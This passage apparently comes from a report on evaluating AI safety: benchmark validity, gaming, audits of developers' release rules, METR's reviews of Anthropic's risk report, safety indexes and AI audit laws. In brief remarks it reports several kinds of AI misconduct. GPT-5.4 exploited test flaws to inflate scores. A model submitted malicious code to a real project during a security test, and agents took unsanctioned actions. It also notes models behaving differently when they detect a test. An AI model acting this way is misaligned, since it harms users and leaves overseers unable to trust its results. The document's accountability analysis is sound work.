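The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA are about as close to capability tests as capability tests are to each other. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how easily this could happen. Its clear questions mostly test reading comprehension, and its creators included them as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

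A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may know more about ethics, and a hospital may not care why an assistant gives fewer dangerous answers. But the score then can't show that the company did any specific safety work, and it may be a poor guide to misuse, which can become more harmful as models improve. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one.

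The figures are rough because the sample was small. With 26 models, the 33% correlation that Ren and colleagues found for one discrimination test could be anywhere from about zero to more than 60%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for a better method. It treats capability as something that can't be observed directly, and uses statistical models to test whether several benchmarks share a signal beyond their individual errors. Ren and colleagues' simpler recommendation, that every new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, would take its makers little work.

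### Being right once and being right every time

Most benchmark scores are averages, and an average can hide how a system fails. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure such failures. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

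| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers to a question must be right. If Claude's errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 23% of the time. It did better because errors tend to cluster on particular questions. Averaged across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

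A safety benchmark that asks each question once gives the same score to a chatbot that always fails on a few harmful requests and one that occasionally fails on all of them. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers to harmful requests break the rules. One in every 100 requests might work every time, so anyone who found one could keep using it. Or every request might work one time in 100, so anyone who repeated a request 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

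Humanity's First Exam is not a safety test, and its results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also gave people only one attempt, so they did not measure whether people are consistent. On that attempt, individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than most of the leading models' averages. A Google model marked the answers, but OpenAI's models took the top two places, and a check with an Anthropic model found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been defensible.

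### Why a published score may not be what it seems

Outsiders usually see only the final number. Four things can make it misleading even if the test is a good one.

**Contamination** is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train on much of the public internet, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Models have done markedly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training. Developers who spend years trying to beat a popular benchmark can also end up with methods that work on little else. Similarly, a model can learn to refuse a request as worded in a safety test but not when it is worded differently.

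Selective reporting can happen before or after the test. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for inclusion but whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. A company can also test many versions and publish only the best result. If it tested 20 versions on 1,000 prompts, and each version broke the rules 1% of the time, each would average ten violations, but there would be a 75% chance that at least one showed five or fewer. If the reference rate were also 1%, that version would earn a grade of Very Good by luck.

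**Unclear versions** arise when the model behind a product changes but the name stays the same. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests to its successor before Kelly and colleagues ran their main tests. They noticed the redirect and left the model out, but a less careful tester might have published the successor's results under the old name.

**Settings** can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got whole families right 35.3% of the time in Humanity's First Exam at a low reasoning setting and 67.6% at its highest. Differences can be even larger for agents, which depend on a "harness" of tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) cites an AISI cybersecurity test in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget,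 so the result was a minimum estimate of what the model could do.

Under the guidance, evaluators should state which of three claims they are testing, because each needs different settings and a single score can't support all three. To find the most a model can do, they should give it the best tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either a shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed in advance. To test safeguards, they should match the resources of the attacker they have in mind.

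Evaluators should check how the model got its score. METR initially estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding these cut the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants reports to disclose such checks, along with the version tested, the tools, the safeguards, the budget and the number of attempts.

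OpenAI advises the people who examine its products to run at least a baseline test of its models through its own Codex tool. That is reasonable if customers use Codex too, though it also ensures that the models are tested in favourable conditions. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for outside verification, agrees that models should be tested with the tools they run in, and compares testing a model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car.

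### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Contamination | Outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good |
| Fresh questions | Contamination, and tuning to an old test | More writing and checking, and scores from different rounds are harder to compare |
| Independent running | Favourable settings and selective reporting | Money, and access to the system |
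| Full logs | Marking errors and unclear settings | Publication exposes the questions and perhaps dangerous answers |
| Error margins | Reading too much into small differences | More questions or repeated runs |

Keeping a benchmark's questions hidden gives only limited protection. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, MLCommons has to send the prompts there, and the developer could record them. MLCommons itself lists this as one way the benchmark could fail. The practice and official prompts also come from the same pool, so a model tuned to the practice prompts may do well on the official ones without being much safer against requests written by other people.

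Testers often compromise by publishing only part of their material. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* provides 66 models' graded responses to each question, so researchers can look for errors that an average would hide. It also notes that the scores come from the benchmark's own leaderboard and that no independent party reran the tests. Testers could release full logs when they retire a set of questions, since those questions no longer need to be secret.

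Reporting error margins is the easiest remedy and would change how people read many results. If a system violates the rules in 10 of the 1,000 prompts in one AILuminate category, the 95% range for its true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a reference rate of 1%, the system would be graded Good, but its true rate could merit any grade from Very Good to Fair. This range reflects only chance variation in which prompts the testers chose, so it doesn't account for a judge that is consistently too strict or a test that measures the wrong thing.

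### Proving which model produced a result

Secure hardware could let a company prove a score without giving the tester its weights or seeing the questions. For the medical assistant, it would work like this:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights. Changing even one weight would give a different code.
2. The laboratory then chooses its questions and encrypts them.
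3. The model and the marking program run in a protected part of a computer chip, which is supposed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside.
4. The chip produces a signed statement with the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program, as well as the score.
5. The hospital checks the signature using a public key from the chip's maker.

Hardware-based verification relies on the chip being secure, but the machine may belong to the company that has a reason to cheat. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD chips. The attacker needs physical access, so an independent data centre would be safer than the company's own.

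A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer, without relying on the chip or revealing anything else about the weights. Producing one takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is not yet practical for thousands of long answers from a frontier model.

If the method holds up, it establishes that a particular model received particular questions under particular settings, gave particular answers and got a particular score from a particular program. It does not establish that:

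- the questions measure safety;
- the program marked the answers correctly;
- the company had not tested 19 other versions first;
- patients use the same model;
- the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

Good procedures can narrow some of these gaps. Publishing the model's fingerprint before anyone writes the questions rules out training that model on them. A public register of every test would expose repeated attempts. The assistant's servers could send the model's fingerprint with each answer, so the hospital could check that it matches the tested version's. But the best-documented problems with AI benchmarks concern validity, contamination and settings, and proof that a company ran a test correctly does not show that the test is good.

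### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. The same argument applies to benchmarks. Before anyone cares about a benchmark, safer systems tend to score higher. Once sales or permission to operate depend on the score, companies try to raise it, and some ways of doing so are cheaper than making the product safer. Companies under pressure will find these, and a high score will then be weaker evidence of safety than before.

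Companies have an obvious way to game AILuminate. A company could attach a disclaimer to every answer about medicine, and nearly all of its violations for health advice would disappear even if the doses it recommended stayed the same. MLCommons' *Technical Users* tells developers that they can keep using the practice test until their model is ready and then submit it for the official one. Developers can use this process to improve their product, but it works equally well for tuning a model just to pass the test.

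Defenders of benchmarks can reply that preparing for a good test improves the product, and car safety partly supports them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test of the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for the same rating. The original test had led to safer cars for drivers, but it did not show how well those cars protected passengers, so the institute began to rate the passenger side too.

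To prevent gaming, MLCommons prohibits developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, and requires the system they advertise to have the same instructions, weights and safety features as the one tested. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. The rules should deter blatant cheating, but it is hard to prove that a company trained its model for the test and not for its users. Hidden questions, regular changes and a variety of tests make gaming harder but do not eliminate it.

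A shared benchmark may be better than none, because without one each company chooses its own test and can pick an easy one. This is a good reason to have benchmarks, but not to let a single score decide whether a product goes on sale.

### Legal threshold or screening tool

A benchmark is fit to serve as a legal threshold if it meets five conditions:

1. The pass mark is an absolute limit based on how much harm is tolerable, and does not move with other companies' products.
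2. There is evidence that systems with better scores cause less harm in real use.
3. The error margin is small enough that a second test would rarely reverse the result.
4. An independent body runs the test on the version for sale, with questions that the company has not seen.
5. The company can challenge a result before someone who has access to the questions and logs.

AILuminate partly meets the fourth condition, but most of its grades are relative and its error bands can cross grade boundaries. MLCommons also warns that good results do not show that a model is safe. It says its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal serious weaknesses but cannot rule them out.

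An imperfect benchmark can still be good enough for screening. If 20 out of 100 medical AI assistants were unsafe, a benchmark that failed 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones would fail 16 unsafe assistants and 8 safe ones. A hospital that dropped all 24 from its list would cut the share of unsafe assistants from 20% to about 5%, and could then test the best remaining candidates on 5,000 questions of its own. A law that used the same benchmark as its threshold would ban eight safe products and allow four unsafe ones to go on sale with official approval.

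Legal thresholds are better suited to narrow properties with definite answers than to broad ones. A regulator could reasonably require that a standard detector recognise at least 99% of an image generator's output as AI-made, because nobody has to interpret the result. For broader properties such as safe medical advice, a law could require human assessors to examine any assistant that scored poorly and let them clear it if the benchmark was wrong. An assistant that passed the benchmark would still have to meet the law's other requirements.

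## Checking an organisation's governance and not only its models

Even a perfect benchmark would measure only a model or a product. The hospital could not use it to learn whether the company behind the medical assistant would hold back the next version if that version failed. That depends on the company's governance, meaning who makes such decisions, with what information and under which rules.

Anthropic recently had a lapse in governance that no benchmark that sends questions to a model would have found. In November 2025 its Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second of six models on both of Stanford's safety benchmarks, while the company's filters against requests for help with biological weapons were not running on its contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026.

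The reverse happened in July 2026. Anthropic received the best governance grade of nine companies in an index described below, and its Claude Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. Anthropic appears in both examples partly because it discloses a lot. It also got the index's highest grade for sharing information.

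Many failures have causes in both an organisation's governance and its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's testing incidents to poor operational security, as well as to the company's models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Design and operating effectiveness

A control is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent a particular problem or catch it early. Auditors of financial controls ask two things about each one:

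- **Design effectiveness:** would the control achieve its purpose if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as written?
- **Operating effectiveness:** did it work that way in practice throughout the period, with such people in charge?

Suppose the company behind the medical assistant has a rule that doctors review each new version within 30 days of its release. This rule is badly designed even if the doctors never miss a deadline, because patients could use an unreviewed version for a month. A rule requiring the review before release is better designed, but it has not operated effectively if two of the year's 26 versions skipped the review.

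Anthropic's filter gap could belong in either category. If the company's plan covered contractors, the control failed in operation, which calls for better monitoring. If nobody thought of contractors when writing the plan, the design was at fault and the plan itself needs to be improved.

An auditor normally checks the design first, since there is little point in testing whether people followed a useless rule. For a board committee of the kind the White House accord requires, the auditor would first check the design by reading the committee's written powers, then look for evidence of operation, such as minutes showing that it once sent a release plan back.

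### Auditing a promise about releases

Suppose the developer of the model inside the medical assistant has promised never to release a model that scores above 20 out of 100 on its bioweapons test unless filters screen every conversation and the head of safety has approved the release in writing. An auditor wants to know whether the developer kept this promise over the past year. (The details are invented.)

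**The auditor should compile its own list of releases.** A release that broke the rule is the one most likely to be missing from the developer's list. For example, the developer might list 14 releases when its server logs and customer bills show 17. The missing three might be two small updates and a preview for one large customer. The developer may reply that a preview is not a release, so its promise should have said whether previews count. The same question arises for models that only staff use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployments.

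**Trace each release to its test results and approval.** The auditor checks that the results belong to the exact version released and that the approval came before the launch. Four of the 17 might look like this:

| Release | Test score | Filters | Written approval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March model | 12 | Not required | Not required | Promise kept |
| June model | 31 | On for everyone | Two days before launch | Promise kept |
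| August update | None; staff reused the June score | On for everyone | None | Cannot tell |
| September preview | 34 | Off for one customer | The day after launch | Promise broken |

The auditor should test the filters by sampling from the record of all conversations. If contractors account for 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. A sample from the filters' own log would include none if the filters were never run on contractors' conversations.

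**The auditor looks for exceptions and late changes.** Staff might have run the test three times and kept the lowest score, or raised the limit from 20 to 35 the week after the June model scored 31. There can be good reasons to change a limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) openly lists new thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. The auditor compares the date of each change with the dates of the test results and finds out who approved the change.

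A company can also withdraw a promise. Critics object that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. An audit of compliance with the new policy would not show that the old one was stricter, so the audit report should also describe any changes to the policy.

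**The auditor interviews staff privately**, choosing whom to see and meeting them without managers or company lawyers. The engineer who launched the September preview might explain that a sales director had promised it to the customer by Friday. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. What staff say in interviews needs support from records, since people misremember and sometimes protect themselves.

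**An auditor should check that the head of safety could stop a launch.** The auditor tries to release a dummy model without approval, to see whether the software blocks it. The auditor also finds out who can overrule the head of safety, and whether the head of safety's bonus depends on launches. Past refusals are good evidence of power. For example, OpenAI delayed a model release in August 2026, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). An auditor would read the internal messages to confirm the reason, because companies also delay products that aren't ready to sell. If the head of safety has never refused a launch, every release may have been fine, or the head of safety may have been unable to refuse.

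Auditors of financial and computer controls routinely list the items, trace them, look for exceptions, interview staff and check a decision-maker's authority. Accountants do much of this for SOC 2 Type 2 reports. Applying the whole procedure to a developer's rules on dangerous models is still mostly a proposal, and would require much more access than most outside assessors get.

### Timing the response to a simulated alarm

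Records show how a company handled the results it got, but those results may all have been reassuring. A drill tests how the company would handle an alarming result. Nuclear plants and hospitals regularly rehearse emergencies, but using a drill to audit an AI developer's release decisions remains a proposal.

Two days before a planned launch, the auditor feeds a false score of 64 into the developer's test system and times what follows. The auditor and the board have agreed the limits beforehand:

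| Step | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst flags the score | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| The head of safety hears about it | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| Someone puts the launch on hold | 24 hours | 41 hours |
| The board's safety committee hears about it | 72 hours | Still not told after 72 hours |

Here the staff recognised the danger quickly, but only one vice-president could lock the release system, and that person was away for the weekend. Records from earlier launches would not have revealed this.

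At least two people at the company need to know about the drill, so that they can stop it before anyone alerts customers or the authorities. Drills can't be too frequent, or staff may mistake a real alarm for another drill. Staff who suspect a drill may also behave better than usual, just as a model may when it detects a test.

Real incidents provide similar evidence. In July, for example, the UK AI Security Institute was slow to detect its agents' unsanctioned actions but quick to contain them.

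### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work with Anthropic shows how far outside review of a developer has got. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which runs to 186 pages, covers its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February. Most of the claims behind the rating fall into three groups:

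1. The models probably lack strong hidden capabilities.
2. Serious misalignment is unlikely.
3. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models were misaligned.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material withheld from the public, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

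Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Unpublished examples in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which worsened their view of the safeguards. Monitoring is also the part of the argument that depends most on how well the company is run.

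The review therefore gives little reassurance about Anthropic's governance. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is fairly safe even at a careless company, but this protection weakens as models improve. The review also did not test operating effectiveness, which would have required examining logs and records as well as the company's description of them.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. That counts in the company's favour, but readers can't know whether a developer with a veto has blocked other reviews.

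METR's (2026) earlier review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report followed a similar pattern. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on its own later tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. An accountant in this position would have to qualify the conclusion or refuse to give one. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", an error that readers of the summary could not have spotted.

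Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

In November METR published two reports based on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A release rule can fail if the company and its auditor disagree about whether a model has reached the danger level.

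METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Greater access made METR better informed, but the redactions meant the public could check less of its reasoning.

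Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead METR's inquiry at OpenAI, thinks outsiders should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim such as "misalignment risk is low", but a weaker one to auditing a release rule, because an auditor can compare a launch date with the date of a signature even while the science of misalignment is unsettled.

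### Scoring companies on a common scale

Few buyers have time to read hundreds of pages about each developer, but they can use two well-known indexes instead. The first is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models and how they build them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release.

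Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test. Stanford HAI notes that this edition was the first to update the original indicators. It was also the first to include xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the average covers a different group of companies. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which suggests that some developers did become more secretive.

Of the 13 companies, seven submitted their own transparency reports and the index team prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Those seven could provide information that the team might not have found for the others.

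The index measures disclosure, so a developer that described its weak filters in detail could outscore one that kept excellent filters secret. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, argued in 2023 that the first edition distorted the idea of transparency and suited companies selling products better than groups releasing open models.

The second index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. An independent panel of experts grades companies on the American scale, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the summer edition, uses 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the overall results and the grades in two of those areas:

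| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
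| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Four of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade, and only Meta got a higher one. However, a small difference in score can change a grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04.

This index measures disclosure, stated policy and conduct together. Ten of its indicators concern information sharing and four concern safety frameworks, which are written policies. It also uses test results such as Stanford's safety benchmarks, so a company's overall grade partly depends on its models. Eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than on governance, and the ninth, Meta, got the same grade for both. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by publishing more without changing how it makes decisions.

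The panel can see when a company weakens a public promise. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Checking whether a company keeps its remaining promises is much harder for the panel. The summer edition came out in July, a month before Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapons filters.

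Companies object that outsiders don't see everything they do. In July 2025, Google DeepMind said an earlier edition did not take all of the company's safety efforts into account. Companies can partly fix this by answering the institute's survey, although their answers are still self-reported. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading developers answered the survey for the first time in the winter edition.

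Readers could also dispute the choice of areas. One area, existential safety, covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity, and no company scored above a D+ in it. A reader who thinks that danger is remote could reasonably give this grade less weight. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The hospital could use either index to decide what to ask a supplier, but it would still need evidence from inside the company.

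### Whistleblowers and incident records

An audit can miss problems that fall outside its timetable or scope. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months, so an annual audit on a random date would probably have taken place while they were off. It would still have missed the problem if the auditor had sampled only customers' chats. An engineer who worked on the contractors' system would have been better placed to notice.

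Research on fraud supports listening to people who report concerns. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 study of occupational fraud, tips uncovered 43% of cases and external audits 3%. However, the study covers only detected frauds, and finding fraud is not the main purpose of most external audits.

A whistleblower at an AI developer can reveal what managers knew and when. The leaked OpenAI emails about staff's cybersecurity concerns are evidence of this kind, and a review of the company's written policies would not have provided it. But a whistleblower may be mistaken, hold a grudge or know only some of the facts, so an auditor should treat the allegation as a reason to look for dated records and other witnesses. For example, if someone reports that managers ignored a test result, the auditor can look for the result, the messages about it and the approval that followed.

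A lack of reports is weak evidence that there are no problems, because staff may be afraid to speak. The auditor can test the reporting channel by checking how quickly managers answered past reports and whether the people who made them later lost their jobs or were denied promotion. Contracts that forbid departing staff to discuss safety would be a warning sign.

Incident records show where controls have failed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists several process failures from Anthropic's August report, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources went unmonitored and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. For each failure, an auditor can work out which control should have prevented it, why that control failed and whether the repair has worked since.

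Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across the records of the cybersecurity incident that its first search had missed.

This makes it misleading to compare companies by their number of incidents. A company that searches hundreds of millions of records will probably find more incidents than a company that barely looks, so punishing companies for the count would discourage them from searching. How long an incident lasted, who discovered it and how much harm it did are better guides to governance. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of a company more promising than assessments of a single model at release. Whistleblower and incident reports that arrive between those assessments can help the assessor decide where to look first, and some will be too urgent to wait for the next assessment.

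## Giving findings legal and commercial consequences

An auditor who discovers that a developer broke its release rule can't fine the developer or withdraw the model. Somebody else has to act on the finding, under a law or a contract. A promise is enforceable if it has four elements, shown here for the invented September preview that went to a customer without filters:

- **A duty.** The developer had to keep the filters on and get written approval before the release.
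- **Someone who may act on a breach.** This could be a regulator, a customer or an injured person.
- **A penalty or lost benefit.** The developer might pay a fine, lose a contract or face a higher insurance premium.
- **A finding that would stand up in a dispute.** The auditor can show a judge the rule, the launch date and the later date on the approval.

The White House accord has a vaguely worded duty and none of the other three. The main laws on AI audits do better, but each has a weak point:

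| Law | Duty | Who may act | Penalty | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | The developer writes the framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register; developers have no duty | State agency | An auditor can lose its status | Nobody has to undergo an audit |
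| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers must show that a system meets the Act's requirements | National authorities | Fines, or withdrawal from sale | Many providers check themselves |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers must have hiring tools audited for bias and publish the results | City consumer department | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation | Employers decide whether the law covers them |

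### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

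The audit duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model helping make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A wrong dose from the medical assistant falls outside this definition.

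From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, decides on releases, protects unreleased weights and manages models that only its own staff use.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. This protects secrets, but it could leave the auditor with little proof if the developer later disputes a finding.

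The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could meet this requirement by testing whether the head of safety can stop a launch.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act allows the same redactions when the attorney general asks to see the report. State lawyers may therefore have to decide whether to sue without reading the most important evidence, although a court could probably order the developer to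 produce it.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A developer becomes liable if it skips the audit, makes materially false statements about its compliance or breaks its own framework. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation, so the attorney general would still have to prove the breach. The maximum fine for a first violation equals 0.2% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue and is no more than Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost. A company that cared only about the fine might skip its first audit. Bad publicity may be a bigger deterrent, because customers can read the published findings.

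### Compliance or safety

The audit required by the Illinois law covers the section on frameworks and transparency reports, but not the separate sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. An auditor would look at incidents mainly through the framework, which has to describe how the developer responds to them. Summaries of the law differ on the audit's scope, and both Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act.

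The auditor also doesn't decide whether the models are safe. The Act requires developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either. The rule that the September preview broke was specific, so an auditor would have to report a deviation and the attorney general could seek a fine. But if the framework had said only that "senior leaders will consider test results before each release", and the leaders had considered the preview's high bioweapons score and released it anyway, the developer would have complied.

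The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer can also weaken a strict framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics can object, but the next auditor will apply the weaker rule.

There is a good argument for limiting auditors to checking compliance. They can establish whether a signature came before a launch, and both sides will probably accept the answer. Whether a safeguard is good enough is much easier to dispute. METR and Anthropic, for example, could not agree on whether the July models had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds. A developer facing a fine over such a judgement could easily find experts to contest it.

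The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, took the other approach. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed verifiers would have assessed whether the largest developers' frameworks "adequately mitigate catastrophic risks". Such an assessment is closer to what the public wants to know, but its findings would be easier to challenge in court.

A legislature could avoid much of this trade-off by setting the minimum safeguards itself and having auditors check compliance. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. But the government would then have to settle the scientific disputes that the Illinois law leaves to developers.

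### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Neither law requires an AI company to undergo an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) mentions "California's new audit requirements".

The first law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate private auditors as independent verification organisations. A state agency must develop the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation by 1 January 2028, so the first designations may come later. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers their expertise and independence. The law states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire one of these organisations.

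The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must keep their evidence for ten years, may not audit their own work, and must state in each report what they could not examine.

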